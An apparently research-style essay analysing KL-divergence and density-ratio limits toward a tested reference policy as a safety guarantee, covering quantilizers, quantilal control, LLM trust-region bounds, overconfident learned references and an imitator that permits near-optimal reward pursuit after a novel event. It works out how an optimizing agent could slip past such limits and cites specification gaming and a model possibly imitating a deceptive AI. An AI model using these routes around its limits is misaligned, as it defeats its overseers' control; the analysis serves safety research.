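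Since the models barely differed elsewhere, the swapped tokens had to account for most of the effect. The informative finding is how few there were, although a few dozen choices are still more than a single decision point. Meng and colleagues also measured accuracy, not harm, and used a different, symmetric divergence. But their results do show that two models can nearly agree at almost every step and still differ greatly in outcome.

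### How soon an agent can outrun its tests

The sum rule gives a rough estimate of how long a tested reference remains informative. Suppose some event has probability $p$ under the reference. An agent can make it certain with the least divergence by reproducing only the reference's runs in which the event happens. Each of those runs becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$.

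An event with probability $1/N$ will appear about once in $N$ test runs, with a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. Making it certain costs $\ln N$ nats. An agent that may diverge by $d$ nats at each step has that much to spend after

$$T=\frac{\ln N}{d}\ \text{steps}.$$

With a million test runs and 0.05 nats per step, this is 276 steps.

| Test runs | 0.05 nats per step | 0.01 nats per step | 0.001 nats per step |
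|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 184 | 921 | 9,210 |
| 1 million | 276 | 1,382 | 13,816 |
| 1 billion | 414 | 2,072 | 20,723 |

With a divergence limit of 0.05 nats per step, increasing testing from a million runs to a billion adds only 138 steps. Halving the limit doubles the number of steps, so for a long task, tightening the limit helps more than running more tests.

The estimate assumes that the agent's own actions decide the event, and that it can spread the necessary deviation over many steps. An agent can't make a bus arrive on time, and under a strict ceiling per step it can't carry over unused divergence from earlier steps to make a single decisive turn. The agent also needs a reason to bring the event about. However, an agent that reaches the one-in-a-million event only half the time needs just 6.2 nats, which takes 124 steps. For example, the formula gives 457 steps for the drifting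 agent's divergence and 10,000 tests, but the agent's average position reaches the one-in-10,000 region after about 350, because half its runs are still short of the region at that point.

### Bounds on the shift in visited states

Total variation gives a direct bound on how much an agent's share of time in each state can differ from the reference's. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved one while developing a method for training agents, such as simulated robots, to earn reward without exceeding a limit on some cost. The method keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which serves as the reference. In the notation used here, their result is

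$$\tfrac12\sum_s|\mu_\pi(s)-\mu_\rho(s)|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\rho}\big[\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\rho)(s)\big].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective number of steps. The fork shows that the bound can't be improved in general. The total variation there is 0.99, and the fork takes up a share $1-\gamma$ of the reference's discounted time, so the right-hand side is $0.99\gamma$, which equals the actual shift. With $\gamma=0.999$, an average total variation of about 0.001 moves about 99% of the agent's discounted time to different states.

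For a run of fixed length, the simplest bound adds up the per-step total variation. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a second bound, which sums the KL divergence and then applies Pinsker's inequality (total variation is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$). The summed KL grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the second bound grows with the square root of that number. For the drifting agent, whose total variation is 0.1 at every step, the two bounds compare as follows.

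| Steps taken | Bound from adding total variation | Bound from summed KL | Actual total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |

A bound of 1 is empty, because total variation can't exceed 1. The KL route stays informative about ten times as long here.

Penalties can accumulate faster than the shift in states. Suppose a car has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of leaving the road, can't get back, and incurs a penalty of 1 for every step off it. The expected total penalty is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as much for twice as many steps. The chance of leaving the road and the average time spent off it afterward both grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, so the expected total grows roughly with the square of the horizon. If the car could return after one step, the expected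 totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The guarantees in *Constrained Policy Optimization* contain the same square, as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in their experiments, which gives 200 effective steps and makes the squared factor 40,000. They acknowledge that updates small enough to satisfy the theory would be impractical, so their algorithm uses a fixed limit on divergence and only approximates the guaranteed update.

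### Averaging over the reference's states

Achiam and colleagues' bound averages over the states the reference visits, whereas the sum rule averages over the agent's. The reference's states are more convenient because a designer can use existing records without first running the agent. They are also enough to detect a departure, because an agent that leaves the reference's usual path must do so from a state on that path, so an average over the reference's records includes the disagreement there.

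They are not enough to monitor what comes next. Suppose the agent at the fork also behaves quite unlike the reference on the side road, with a divergence of 5 nats at each of the 999 remaining steps. Averaged over the agent's states, the divergence is 5 nats per step. The reference is on the side road in only 1% of runs, so averaging over its states gives

$$\frac{4.6+0.01\times 999\times 5}{1000}\approx 0.055\ \text{nats per step}.$$

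If the reference took the side road once in a million runs, its average divergence would be 0.014 nats, almost all of it from the fork. Li and colleagues prove that a limit on the reference's average does not limit the divergence in the worst state. In their example, the reference reaches one state with probability $p$, and the divergence is 1 nat there and zero everywhere else. The sum over a run then averages $p$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

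An average of per-step KL divergences doesn't always correspond to a divergence between trajectories. Putting the agent first in the KL divergence and averaging over the agent's states gives the trajectory-level divergence derived above. By the same derivation, putting the reference first and averaging over the reference's states gives the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(P_\rho\|P_\pi)$. The reverse divergence is a poor safety limit for whole runs, as it is for single choices, because it can stay small even when the agent does something the reference never does. Achiam and colleagues' method puts the agent first but averages over the reference's states, so it gives neither the trajectory-level divergence nor its reverse.

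### Bounds for long answers from language models

The horizon has become a practical problem in reinforcement learning for language models because answers now run to thousands of tokens. The reference here is usually a recent copy of the model, and the trainer uses that copy's answers to update the current model. Even when the two have identical parameters, their probabilities can differ slightly because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model.

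To judge an update, the trainer takes answers from the older copy of the model and reweights each token by the ratio of the two models' probabilities. This estimate ignores how an early change affects everything after it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the resulting error is $2T(T-1)\varepsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\varepsilon$ is the largest total variation distance between the two models at any token. For an answer of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, Li and colleagues calculate a bound of 1,677, even though the reward can't exceed 1.

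Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds by using the divergence over the whole answer as well as the largest divergence at any single token. If the whole-answer divergence is 0.01 nats, the bound falls from 1,677 to 8.2, and further information about total variation lowers it to 4.1. Even 4.1 exceeds the reward's entire range in this example, although Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as non-vacuous. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives another bound, equal to four times the summed total variation averaged over the older copy's answers. This bound grows in proportion to the answer's length rather than its square, but could still reach 116 under the same per-token limit.

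These large numbers describe the accuracy of a training estimate, not how much the two models' behavior could differ. At 0.0001 nats per token, the whole answer can diverge by at most 0.41 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected rewards then differ by at most 0.45, or by 0.07 if the total divergence is 0.01 nats. The sum over the trajectory is more useful to a designer who wants to know how differently the agent could behave.

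Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that both large single departures and accumulated small ones matter. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and discarded whole answers that exceeded a divergence limit. Training stayed stable with a limit of 0.05 nats on the worst token, and also with a limit of 0.001 on the average. It failed when they doubled either limit and used it alone, but the two doubled limits worked together. The worst-token limit roughly catches large single departures, and the average limit catches accumulated small ones. The evidence comes from one model and one mathematics exam. The method also only filters the training data, so it doesn't directly prevent the trained model from diverging further on new questions.

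Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, also take a token's position into account. Their error bound weights a change at token $t$ in proportion to the $T-t$ tokens still to come, so they set stricter limits early in an answer and relax them toward the end. A second rule caps the average divergence over everything written so far, which leaves less room for further change in an answer that has already drifted. Setting this cap to half the per-token limit halves the error bound. Unlike the trajectory-level KL, these rules treat early and late divergence differently. Mao and colleagues report more stable training and better mathematics scores for models of several sizes, but they didn't test whether the limits prevent harmful behavior.

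### Natural text and long-term plans

The original post in the online discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that limiting policy changes may make trained models less likely to find bizarre solutions to their objectives. It adds that designers want to limit changes in the distribution of outcomes, not of actions. A more doubtful passage in the discussion describes the KL term as working mostly from sentence to sentence, so that it prevents gibberish but does little to restrain long-term plans. The model could still exploit a flaw in its reward through well-written paragraphs that lead naturally to the exploit.

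No experiment backs this intuition, but the sum rule supports much of it. Suppose the reference model would begin some harmful plan in one answer out of a million and, once it had begun, would continue fluently. Always beginning the plan adds 13.8 nats to the divergence, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 10,000. Gibberish adds to the divergence at every token. If the reference gives each nonsensical token a probability of one in 10,000, an answer of 1,000 such tokens adds about 9,200 nats. At any given penalty coefficient, justifying the gibberish takes more than 600 times as much reward as justifying the plan.

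The penalty still applies to the plan because it covers the whole answer. A limit on total divergence below 13.8 nats would prevent the agent from always choosing the plan. The penalty also grows if the reference would tend to abandon the plan, since the agent then has to depart from the reference again at each point where the reference would have stopped. The outcome is a function of the trajectory, so the outcome distributions can't diverge by more than the trajectory distributions do. A limit on the total therefore restricts outcomes, which was the aim in the post, while a fixed limit per token restricts them less as answers get longer.

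## Carrying the reference's tested safety over to the agent

The per-step safety argument fails if the reference behaves badly in a state that only the agent reaches. A designer who limits divergence over whole runs can use a different argument:

1. Complete runs of the reference rarely cause harm.
2. The agent's distribution over complete runs stays within a divergence budget of the reference's.
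3. Therefore, the agent rarely causes harm.

### Why strange states need no separate premise

Let $p$ be the probability that the reference produces a harmful run, and $x$ the probability that the agent does. The argument is valid because these two rates can't diverge by more than the trajectory distributions do, so the budget limits how far $x$ can rise above $p$.

This reasoning doesn't require examining individual states. Suppose the reference would always do something disastrous in some strange state. If it reaches that state in one run in a million, $p$ already includes the disaster at that rate, and the budget limits how much more often the agent can get there. If it reaches the state in one run in a hundred, premise 1 is false, and a few hundred test runs would probably expose the problem. The agent at the fork took the side road 100 times as often as its reference and then copied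 the reference exactly, so the designer can be sure, without knowing anything about the road, that any harm there became at most 100 times as frequent.

### Three limits on a one-in-a-million harm

How much protection the argument gives depends on the measure of divergence. An agent that reproduces only a fraction $1/e$ (about 37%) of the reference's runs, and makes each of them $e$ times as likely, has a KL divergence of 1 nat, a chi-squared divergence of $e-1$ (about 1.72), and a maximum density ratio of $e$. These values can serve as limits for a fair comparison, because each just allows this agent, but some of them also allow far more dangerous agents.

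Under the ratio limit, every harmful run becomes at most $e$ times as likely, so $x\le ep$. For chi-squared, the divergence between the two rates of harm is $(x-p)^2/(p(1-p))$, which gives

$$x\ \le\ p+\sqrt{1.72\,p(1-p)}.$$

For KL, the condition is

$$x\ln\frac{x}{p}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}\ \le\ 1,$$

which has to be solved numerically. The table gives the highest rate of harm that each limit allows the agent.

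| Limit over the whole run | Reference harms 1 run in a million | Reference harms 1 run in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared of 1.72 | 0.13% | 0.0041% |
| Maximum ratio of $e$ | 0.00027% | 0.00000027% |

Making the reference a thousand times safer lowers the ratio bound by a factor of 1,000 and the chi-squared bound by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The KL bound hardly changes, because the harm's probability under the reference enters it only through a logarithm. Lowering the KL bound to about 0.16% for the one-in-a-million harm would require the designer to limit the KL divergence to 0.01 nats for the entire run.

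These figures describe the worst agent that each limit allows. An agent with a KL limit of 1 nat causes harm in 9.5% of runs only if all of its permitted divergence from the reference goes toward making that harm more likely. Optimization favors this only if the harm earns proxy reward, but a designer who knows only the KL divergence can't rule it out.

The ratio limit has the opposite fault of excluding many agents that may be harmless. The drifting agent, which slightly prefers stepping right, has a KL divergence of 8.05 nats over 400 steps. Its maximum ratio is about $5\times10^{31}$, but this comes from the run in which every step goes right, which the agent would almost never produce.

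### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 as an agent with a built-in maximum ratio. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as a compromise between a human and an agent that maximizes expected utility. A quantilizer ranks the reference's possible choices by expected utility and samples from the best fraction $q$ of them, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. With $q=1$ it imitates the reference, and as $q$ shrinks toward zero it approaches the best choice the reference might make.

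A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ ranks the shopper's plans for a whole day by the average number of apples they bring home, then draws from the top 10%.

| Plan | Shopper | Average apples | Quantilizer, $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, two packs | 3% | 6 | 30% |
| Bus, two packs | 6% | 4 | 60% |
| Walk, one pack | 27% | 3 | 10% |
| Bus, one pack | 54% | 2 | 0% |
| Stay at home | 10% | 0 | 0% |

The first two plans make up 9% of the shopper's days, so the quantilizer takes the last 1% from the third. It averages 4.5 apples a day, compared with her 2.31.

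No plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If each choice $a$ has a hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{\rho(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[c].$$

A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ therefore has an expected cost at most 10 times the reference's, and one with $q=0.01$ at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know which choices are costly. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), which restates and extends Taylor's theorems, also shows that the quantilizer has the best guarantee in this setting. If another agent makes some choice more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference does, the hidden cost might fall entirely on that choice.

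This result also applies to agents that weigh reward against resemblance to the reference and then take the single best action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, the reference takes each exact action with probability zero. The maximum ratio is then infinite, and Carey notes that the possible loss has no limit.

Each halving of $q$ discards the worse half of the remaining choices, so researchers measure a quantilizer's optimization as $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. Ten bits correspond to $q=1/1024$. In nats, the same quantity is $\ln(1/q)$, which equals the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference when the cutoff falls exactly between two choices.

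LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* presents the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes a simple way to approximate one by drawing several answers from a language model trained on human text and returning the best. The guarantee still holds, because the best of $N$ samples can be harmful only if at least one of them is, and the probability of that is at most $N$ times the reference's probability of producing a harmful answer.

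MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid building an unrestrained maximizer to reach its goal if doing so would be bizarre behavior for its reference. This is a reply to critics, who often object that an agent that settles for less than the maximum might build one. For example, if the reference would build such a machine in one run in a million, a quantilizer of whole policies with $q=0.01$ would build it in at most one run in 10,000.

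### Choosing a policy or choosing each action

An agent's trajectory depends on the environment as well as the agent's choices. The shopping robot can't select only the days on which the bus arrives on time. It can choose among complete plans, as in the table, and each plan leads to the same mixture of outcomes as it did for the shopper. Since no plan becomes more than 10 times as likely, no trajectory does either.

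Applying the same $q$ to each decision separately gives a different agent. At home, walking is the best option and the shopper walks on 30% of days, so the top 10% contains only walking. At the market, the top 10% contains only buying two packs. The robot now walks and buys two packs every day, which the shopper does on 3% of days. This makes the plan 33 times as likely, although neither decision exceeded the limit of becoming 10 times as likely.

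The gap widens with the length of the task. If the ratio is limited to 1.1 at each step, it can still reach $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, over 100 steps. Suppose some harm requires one particular action at every step, and the reference takes that action 87.1% of the time. The reference then completes the sequence in one run in a million, while an agent that raises each probability to 95.8% completes it in 1.4% of runs.

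To keep the factor for the whole run at 2, the designer would have to cap each step's factor at about 1.007. At a fork where the reference takes each of two roads half the time, this cap lets the agent take its preferred road at most 50.35% of the time. A quantilizer over whole policies with $q=0.5$ has the same overall guarantee but could take its preferred road every time, because it can concentrate its departures from the reference on the choices that matter most.

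MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is not a problem if the decisions are independent and their harms add up. An agent that causes ten times the reference's harm on each of 100 days causes ten times its total harm. Repetition becomes dangerous when harm depends on a combination of actions. If a disaster requires three unusual steps, each with a probability of 1% under the reference, the reference causes it once in a million runs. An agent that quantilizes each step with $q=0.1$ could raise each probability to 10% and cause the disaster once in a thousand runs.

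### Good deeds that hide harm

The proof of the $1/q$ bound assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning that the reference does no good beyond what the proxy reward measures. Carey drops this assumption. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't, and assumes only that the reference's average implicit reward is at least $-k$.

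If the implicit reward is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most $k/q$ to hidden harm. If it can be as high as $c$, the possible loss grows to

$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

For example, suppose the 10% of actions with the highest proxy reward each do 55 units of hidden harm, while the others each do 5 units of hidden good. The reference loses only 1 unit on average, because the good offsets most of the harm. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes only the harmful actions, so it loses 55. If there is no limit on the hidden good, only pure imitation ($q=1$) has any guarantee. A designer relying on premise 1 should therefore count the harmful runs, not the net benefit of all runs.

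Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In the first, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, although the aim was to keep moving without falling. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right when it should have been heading for the finish line. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the human episodes with the highest proxy reward.

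In all three tasks, agents trained only to maximize the proxy exploited it and did badly at the real aim. The quantilizers did better than these agents, but they clearly beat imitation of every human episode only in the hopping robot task, and only when the network learned from the top 1%. In the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those tasks was pinball, the only one where the theory offers a guarantee.

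This doesn't contradict the theory, which limits hidden losses but doesn't guarantee an improvement on imitation. The networks also only approximated true quantilizers, and they had little training data when $q$ was small, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. The experiments support the modest claim that staying near human play protects against exploiting the reward, but they provide little evidence of how closely a trained quantilizer keeps to its $1/q$ limit.

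### Quantilal control

Choosing among all possible policies quickly becomes impractical, since even 20 states with two actions each allow about a million deterministic policies. Vanessa Kosoy's quantilal control avoids listing every policy by working with a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The designer must know the transition probabilities, the proxy reward and the reference's occupancy measure $\mu_\rho$.

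The unknown part is a penalty for each state, which is never negative. The designer assumes only that the reference's average penalty over its own occupancy measure is at most some amount $\eta$. The agent then prepares for the worst penalty consistent with that assumption, which puts everything on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately. This leads to the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[R(s)]-\eta\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_\rho(s)}\Big).$$

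Its value is a lower bound on the agent's average reward after subtracting the hidden penalty. If the agent visits no state more than ten times as often as the reference does, its average penalty is at most ten times the reference's. This limit also rules out any state the reference never visits.

In the fork example, the reference takes the side road 1% of the time. If its hidden penalty averages at most 0.001, the penalty for an agent that always takes the side road could average 0.1, because that agent visits the side road's states 100 times as much. The quantilal policy takes the side road every time if doing so adds more than 0.1 to the average proxy reward, and otherwise copies the reference's 1%.

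*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that a computer can find a quantilal policy exactly, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The method solves a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, in which the unknowns are the shares of time spent in each state-action pair. These shares must add up to 1 and be consistent with the transition probabilities. Dividing each pair's share by the share of its state gives the probability that the agent takes that action in that state.

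In a state that the agent is never supposed to visit, this division is again 0/0. Kosoy's algorithm allows any action there, which is harmless if the model of the environment is correct. If an unmodeled event puts the agent in such a state, the method does not determine its next action.

The form of the penalty also limits the guarantee. The penalty applies to each state separately, so it can account for a disaster that requires three unusual steps only if the state records which of those steps the agent has already taken. The objective also divides by $\mu_\rho(s)$, so a designer who overestimates how often the reference visits a rare state will let the agent go there too often.

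### How many harmless runs are enough

Premise 1 needs evidence, and a record of harmless runs provides only limited evidence. If the reference causes harm with probability $p$ in each independent run, it completes $N$ runs without harm with probability $(1-p)^N$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. A million harmless runs therefore show only that the probability of harm per run is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence.

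The agent's budget then determines how far its harm rate can exceed the highest rate that the tests couldn't rule out for the reference. After a million harmless reference runs, the three limits above guarantee that the agent's harm rate is at most 10.5% for KL, 0.23% for chi-squared and 0.0008% for the maximum ratio. The next table gives the number of harmless reference runs needed to show that the agent meets a target harm rate.

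| Highest acceptable harm rate for the agent | KL of 1 nat | Chi-squared of 1.72 | Maximum ratio of $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 100 | $2\times10^{46}$ | 52,000 | 820 |
| 1 run in 1,000 | more than $10^{438}$ | 5.2 million | 8,200 |
| 1 run in a million | more than $10^{434{,}000}$ | 5 trillion | 8.2 million |

A KL limit of 1 nat alone could not support a useful guarantee, however much we tested the reference. With a ratio limit, the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the allowed ratio. A quantilizer with $q=0.001$ would need 3 billion harmless reference runs to meet the one-in-a-million target.

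Even these numbers are valid only if the tests are ideal. The runs must take place in the environment where the agent will act and last as long as the agent's own, and testers must be able to recognize harm, including harm that appears after a run ends. If a complete run is ten years of service, a million runs require ten million years of observation. A large human population could supply some of that observation, though not under identical conditions.

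Rare but enormous harms are especially hard to test for. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the safety guarantee disappears if a choice's hidden harm has no upper limit. The proof strictly needs only a finite average harm under the reference, but that average may be impossible to estimate from tests. For example, a disaster that does a billion units of harm and occurs once in ten million runs adds 100 units to the average, but a million test runs have only about a 10% chance of including one.

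Given these demands, a designer might prefer to test the agent directly, which involves no amplification. Under the same ideal conditions, a million harmless runs of the agent would bound its probability of harm at three in a million. The argument from the reference is useful when people already have a long record of the reference's behavior, or when a single test of the agent could be catastrophic. It also helps if the agent might recognize a test and behave differently, since premise 2 concerns the agent's actual probabilities.

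### How much optimization a safe budget leaves

Suppose the reference has completed a million harmless runs, and the designer will accept harm from the agent in one run in 10,000. The allowed ratio is 33, or about five bits. If a run contains 10,000 decisions, the agent can pick the option it prefers in five decisions where the reference would choose between two options with equal probability, but it must copy the reference in all the others. Each additional bit of optimization doubles the number of tests required.

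A designer could start a new run every day and renew the budget each time. The agent would then get five bits a day, but the guarantee would cover only one day at a time. A daily risk of one in 10,000 adds up to about 10% over 1,000 days, and the guarantee would not cover harms that build up over several days.

Jermyn makes a similar objection to quantilizers built from language models. He thinks a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. Sampling is also an inefficient way to gain power, because 20 bits of optimization require about a million samples for every answer. He suspects that developers would do better to train a larger model for longer. MIRI's announcement mentions a variant by Taylor, "targeted impact", that might bring more of the benefits of maximization without proportional drawbacks. Jermyn writes that he couldn't follow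 where the improvement comes from, since the resulting algorithm seems to be the same.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter expects more trouble from reference models that are already unsafe than from quantilizers amplifying rare harms. The commenter also suggests that training a second model on the selected answers might avoid most of the computation.

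When optimization is limited, the better solution is to start with a more capable reference, which needs less change. Suppose a cautious reference solves some problem in one run in a million and causes harm in one in a billion. An agent that always solves the problem must make the successful runs a million times as likely, so its harm rate could rise by the same factor, to one in 1,000. A more capable reference might solve the problem in one run in ten and cause harm in one in a million. Success then needs to become only 10 times as likely, so the agent's harm rate is at most one in 100,000. This limit is a hundred times lower than the first agent's, even though the more capable reference causes harm a thousand times as often as the cautious one.

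That guarantee requires about 3 million harmless runs of the more capable reference, since the cautious reference's record is not evidence of its safety. Greater capability can also bring new dangers. Jermyn imagines asking a language model to answer as an extremely capable biologist, who invents a beneficial technology that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. He also worries that rare samples could come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that is posing as a good human.

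Another commenter suggests improving the reference gradually by feeding its outputs back into its training, so that its typical research improves. Jermyn finds a gradual path somewhat better than asking for superhuman work at once, but not very comforting, because it could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The density ratios also multiply across rounds. Ten rounds that each keep the better half of the outputs can make some behavior 1,024 times as likely as under the original reference, so designers can't rely on the original tests without also testing the new reference.

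## Learned references in unfamiliar states

The trajectory-level safety argument requires evidence of how often the reference's own runs cause harm. If the reference is a model trained on human behavior, a designer might use the record of harm caused by humans, since people have been acting for far longer than anyone could test the model. This works only if the model would act as its demonstrators would, including in states they never entered.

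Training gives little assurance of that. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) defines an imitator's error as an average over the situations that the expert meets. With $D$ for the demonstrator, $\rho$ for the learned reference, and situations simplified to states, the error is

$$\sum_s \mu_D(s)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(D(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

A state that the demonstrator never enters has zero weight, so the model can predict anything there without changing its score. Testing on held-out demonstrations doesn't reveal the problem, because they come from the same states as the training data. In other states the model extrapolates, and it may put nearly all its probability on an action that nobody demonstrated or spread it over actions that the demonstrator would never take.

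### A reference that is too sure

In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots with a KL penalty toward a learned reference. In one task, for which they had 25 demonstrations, a five-fingered hand had to unlatch a door and pull it open. Because actions in these tasks are continuous, the reference was a neural network that predicted a bell curve over actions for each state. The mean was the network's estimate of the expert's action, and the variance represented the uncertainty in that estimate.

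Rudner and colleagues found that, on the door task, the learned reference policy's variance was small along the expert's path and fell nearly to zero away from it. A well-calibrated model would predict a larger variance in states unlike its data. The variance away from the path also kept falling as training went on, because the training objective rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations and does nothing to keep the variance up elsewhere.

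A small variance makes the KL penalty very steep. If the agent's bell curve has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the reference's and its mean is a distance $m$ away, the divergence is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. For $m=0.2$, reducing $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the divergence from 2 nats to 200, and the pull on the agent's actions during training grows in the same proportion. The penalty is therefore strongest in the states where the reference's guess has the least support.

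To isolate the effect, the researchers took a reference whose mean actions earned 60% of the best achievable reward and changed only its variance, setting it to constant values between 0.001 and 0.01. As the variance fell, the penalty and the training updates became enormous, and the agent learned slowly or not at all. At still smaller variances, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent.

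Several obvious repairs failed. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty from becoming extremely large but still holds the agent near the reference's poor guess, and the neural references in the experiments already had a minimum of about 0.01. Rewarding spread-out predictions during training produced isolated patches of high variance, but the variance was still higher near the data than away from it. An ensemble, which combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, kept its variance in only some unfamiliar regions.

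The remedy was a Gaussian process, a method that predicts an action by comparing the current state with every recorded one. Statisticians call it non-parametric because it doesn't compress the record into a fixed number of parameters. Suppose the record contains one exact demonstration, and the variance of the predicted action is 1 without any data. With the similarity measure that Rudner and colleagues used for walking and running tasks, the variance at distance $d$ from the recorded state is $1-e^{-d^2}$, with distance in suitable units. The variance is therefore 0 at the recorded state, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3.

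With this reference, the agent reached a stable 90% success rate at opening the door within 100,000 steps of interaction, while the best earlier method needed four times as many. Most of the benefit came from the variance. The researchers tested this by giving all the references the same mean actions, which opened the door about 80% of the time by themselves. The agent then reached nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variance but at most 20% with the variances of the neural alternatives. So a penalty toward an overconfident reference left the agent far less successful than the mean actions alone.

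The Gaussian process also needed little data. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15. But it takes more computing time, because each prediction uses every recorded step. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

Rudner and colleagues measured reward and task success, not harm, but the same overconfidence would undermine a safety limit. A strict limit around an overconfident reference forces the agent to take one particular action that no demonstration supports, and the per-step safety argument holds only if that action is acceptable.

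### Wide uncertainty and room for an optimizer

A Gaussian process predicts a wide bell curve far from its data, so an agent can depart from it there with little divergence. If the agent's mean action is 2 units from the reference's, the divergence is 200 nats when both standard deviations are 0.1, but only 2 nats when both are 1. Rudner and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the agent copies the expert near the demonstrations and explores elsewhere, where it may find better actions than the reference's poor guess.

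A designer who uses the limit to prevent harm wants it to be tightest in unfamiliar states, because nobody has checked the agent's options there. A wide reference makes the limit loosest in those states, which gives a reward-maximizing agent a reason to seek them out.

In a 2025 paper at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Cohen and colleagues analyze this danger for a reference with ideal uncertainty. They first prove that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee that an agent stays close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take some action, and the imitator gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. By the training measure above, the imitator's error is only 0.001 nats. An agent that takes the action 5% of the time diverges from the imitator by only 0.15 nats, but its divergence from the people is infinite because they never take that action.

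Two policies can both be close to a third in KL divergence and still be far from each other, which can't happen with ordinary distances. Training puts the demonstrator first in the divergence, which penalizes the model for missing things that people do but hardly at all for adding things they don't. A safety limit puts the agent first, so it depends on the small probabilities the model gives to actions people don't take, which training barely constrains.

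### The price of switching after a new event

The imitator in Cohen and colleagues' main theorem considers every computer program that could describe how people act. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and the weight rises or falls according to how well the program has predicted people so far. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction. No computer can carry it out exactly, but theorists use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded learning.

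The proof starts from any program that predicts human behavior. It constructs a second program that makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens, and from then on predicts nearly optimal pursuit of the agent's reward. The second program needs $\Delta$ extra bits to describe the event, the reward, a target level of reward, and a search for a policy that reaches the target. Its prior weight is therefore about $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.

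If $E$ has never happened before, the two programs have made exactly the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights is still $2^{-\Delta}$ however much data the imitator has seen. This is true for every program in the mixture. When $E$ happens, at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight is thus on programs that predict reward-seeking. The imitator gives each sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that a nearly optimal policy gives it, and that policy's divergence from the imitator is at most

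$$\ln 2^{\Delta}=\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats}.$$

The bound in the published theorem is somewhat looser. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, for example, the agent can pursue its reward almost optimally for the rest of its life with a total divergence of 69 nats from the reference policy. Over a million steps, this averages 0.00007 nats per step.

The penalty stays bounded because the imitator updates on the agent's actions as though people had chosen them. Suppose that after a new event, the imitator puts a weight of 1 in 1,000 on the hypothesis that people will now do X at every step, and the rest on hypotheses that give X a 1% chance at each step. The agent does X at every step.

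| Step | Weight on "always X" before the step | Imitator's probability of X | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 90.9% | 91.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

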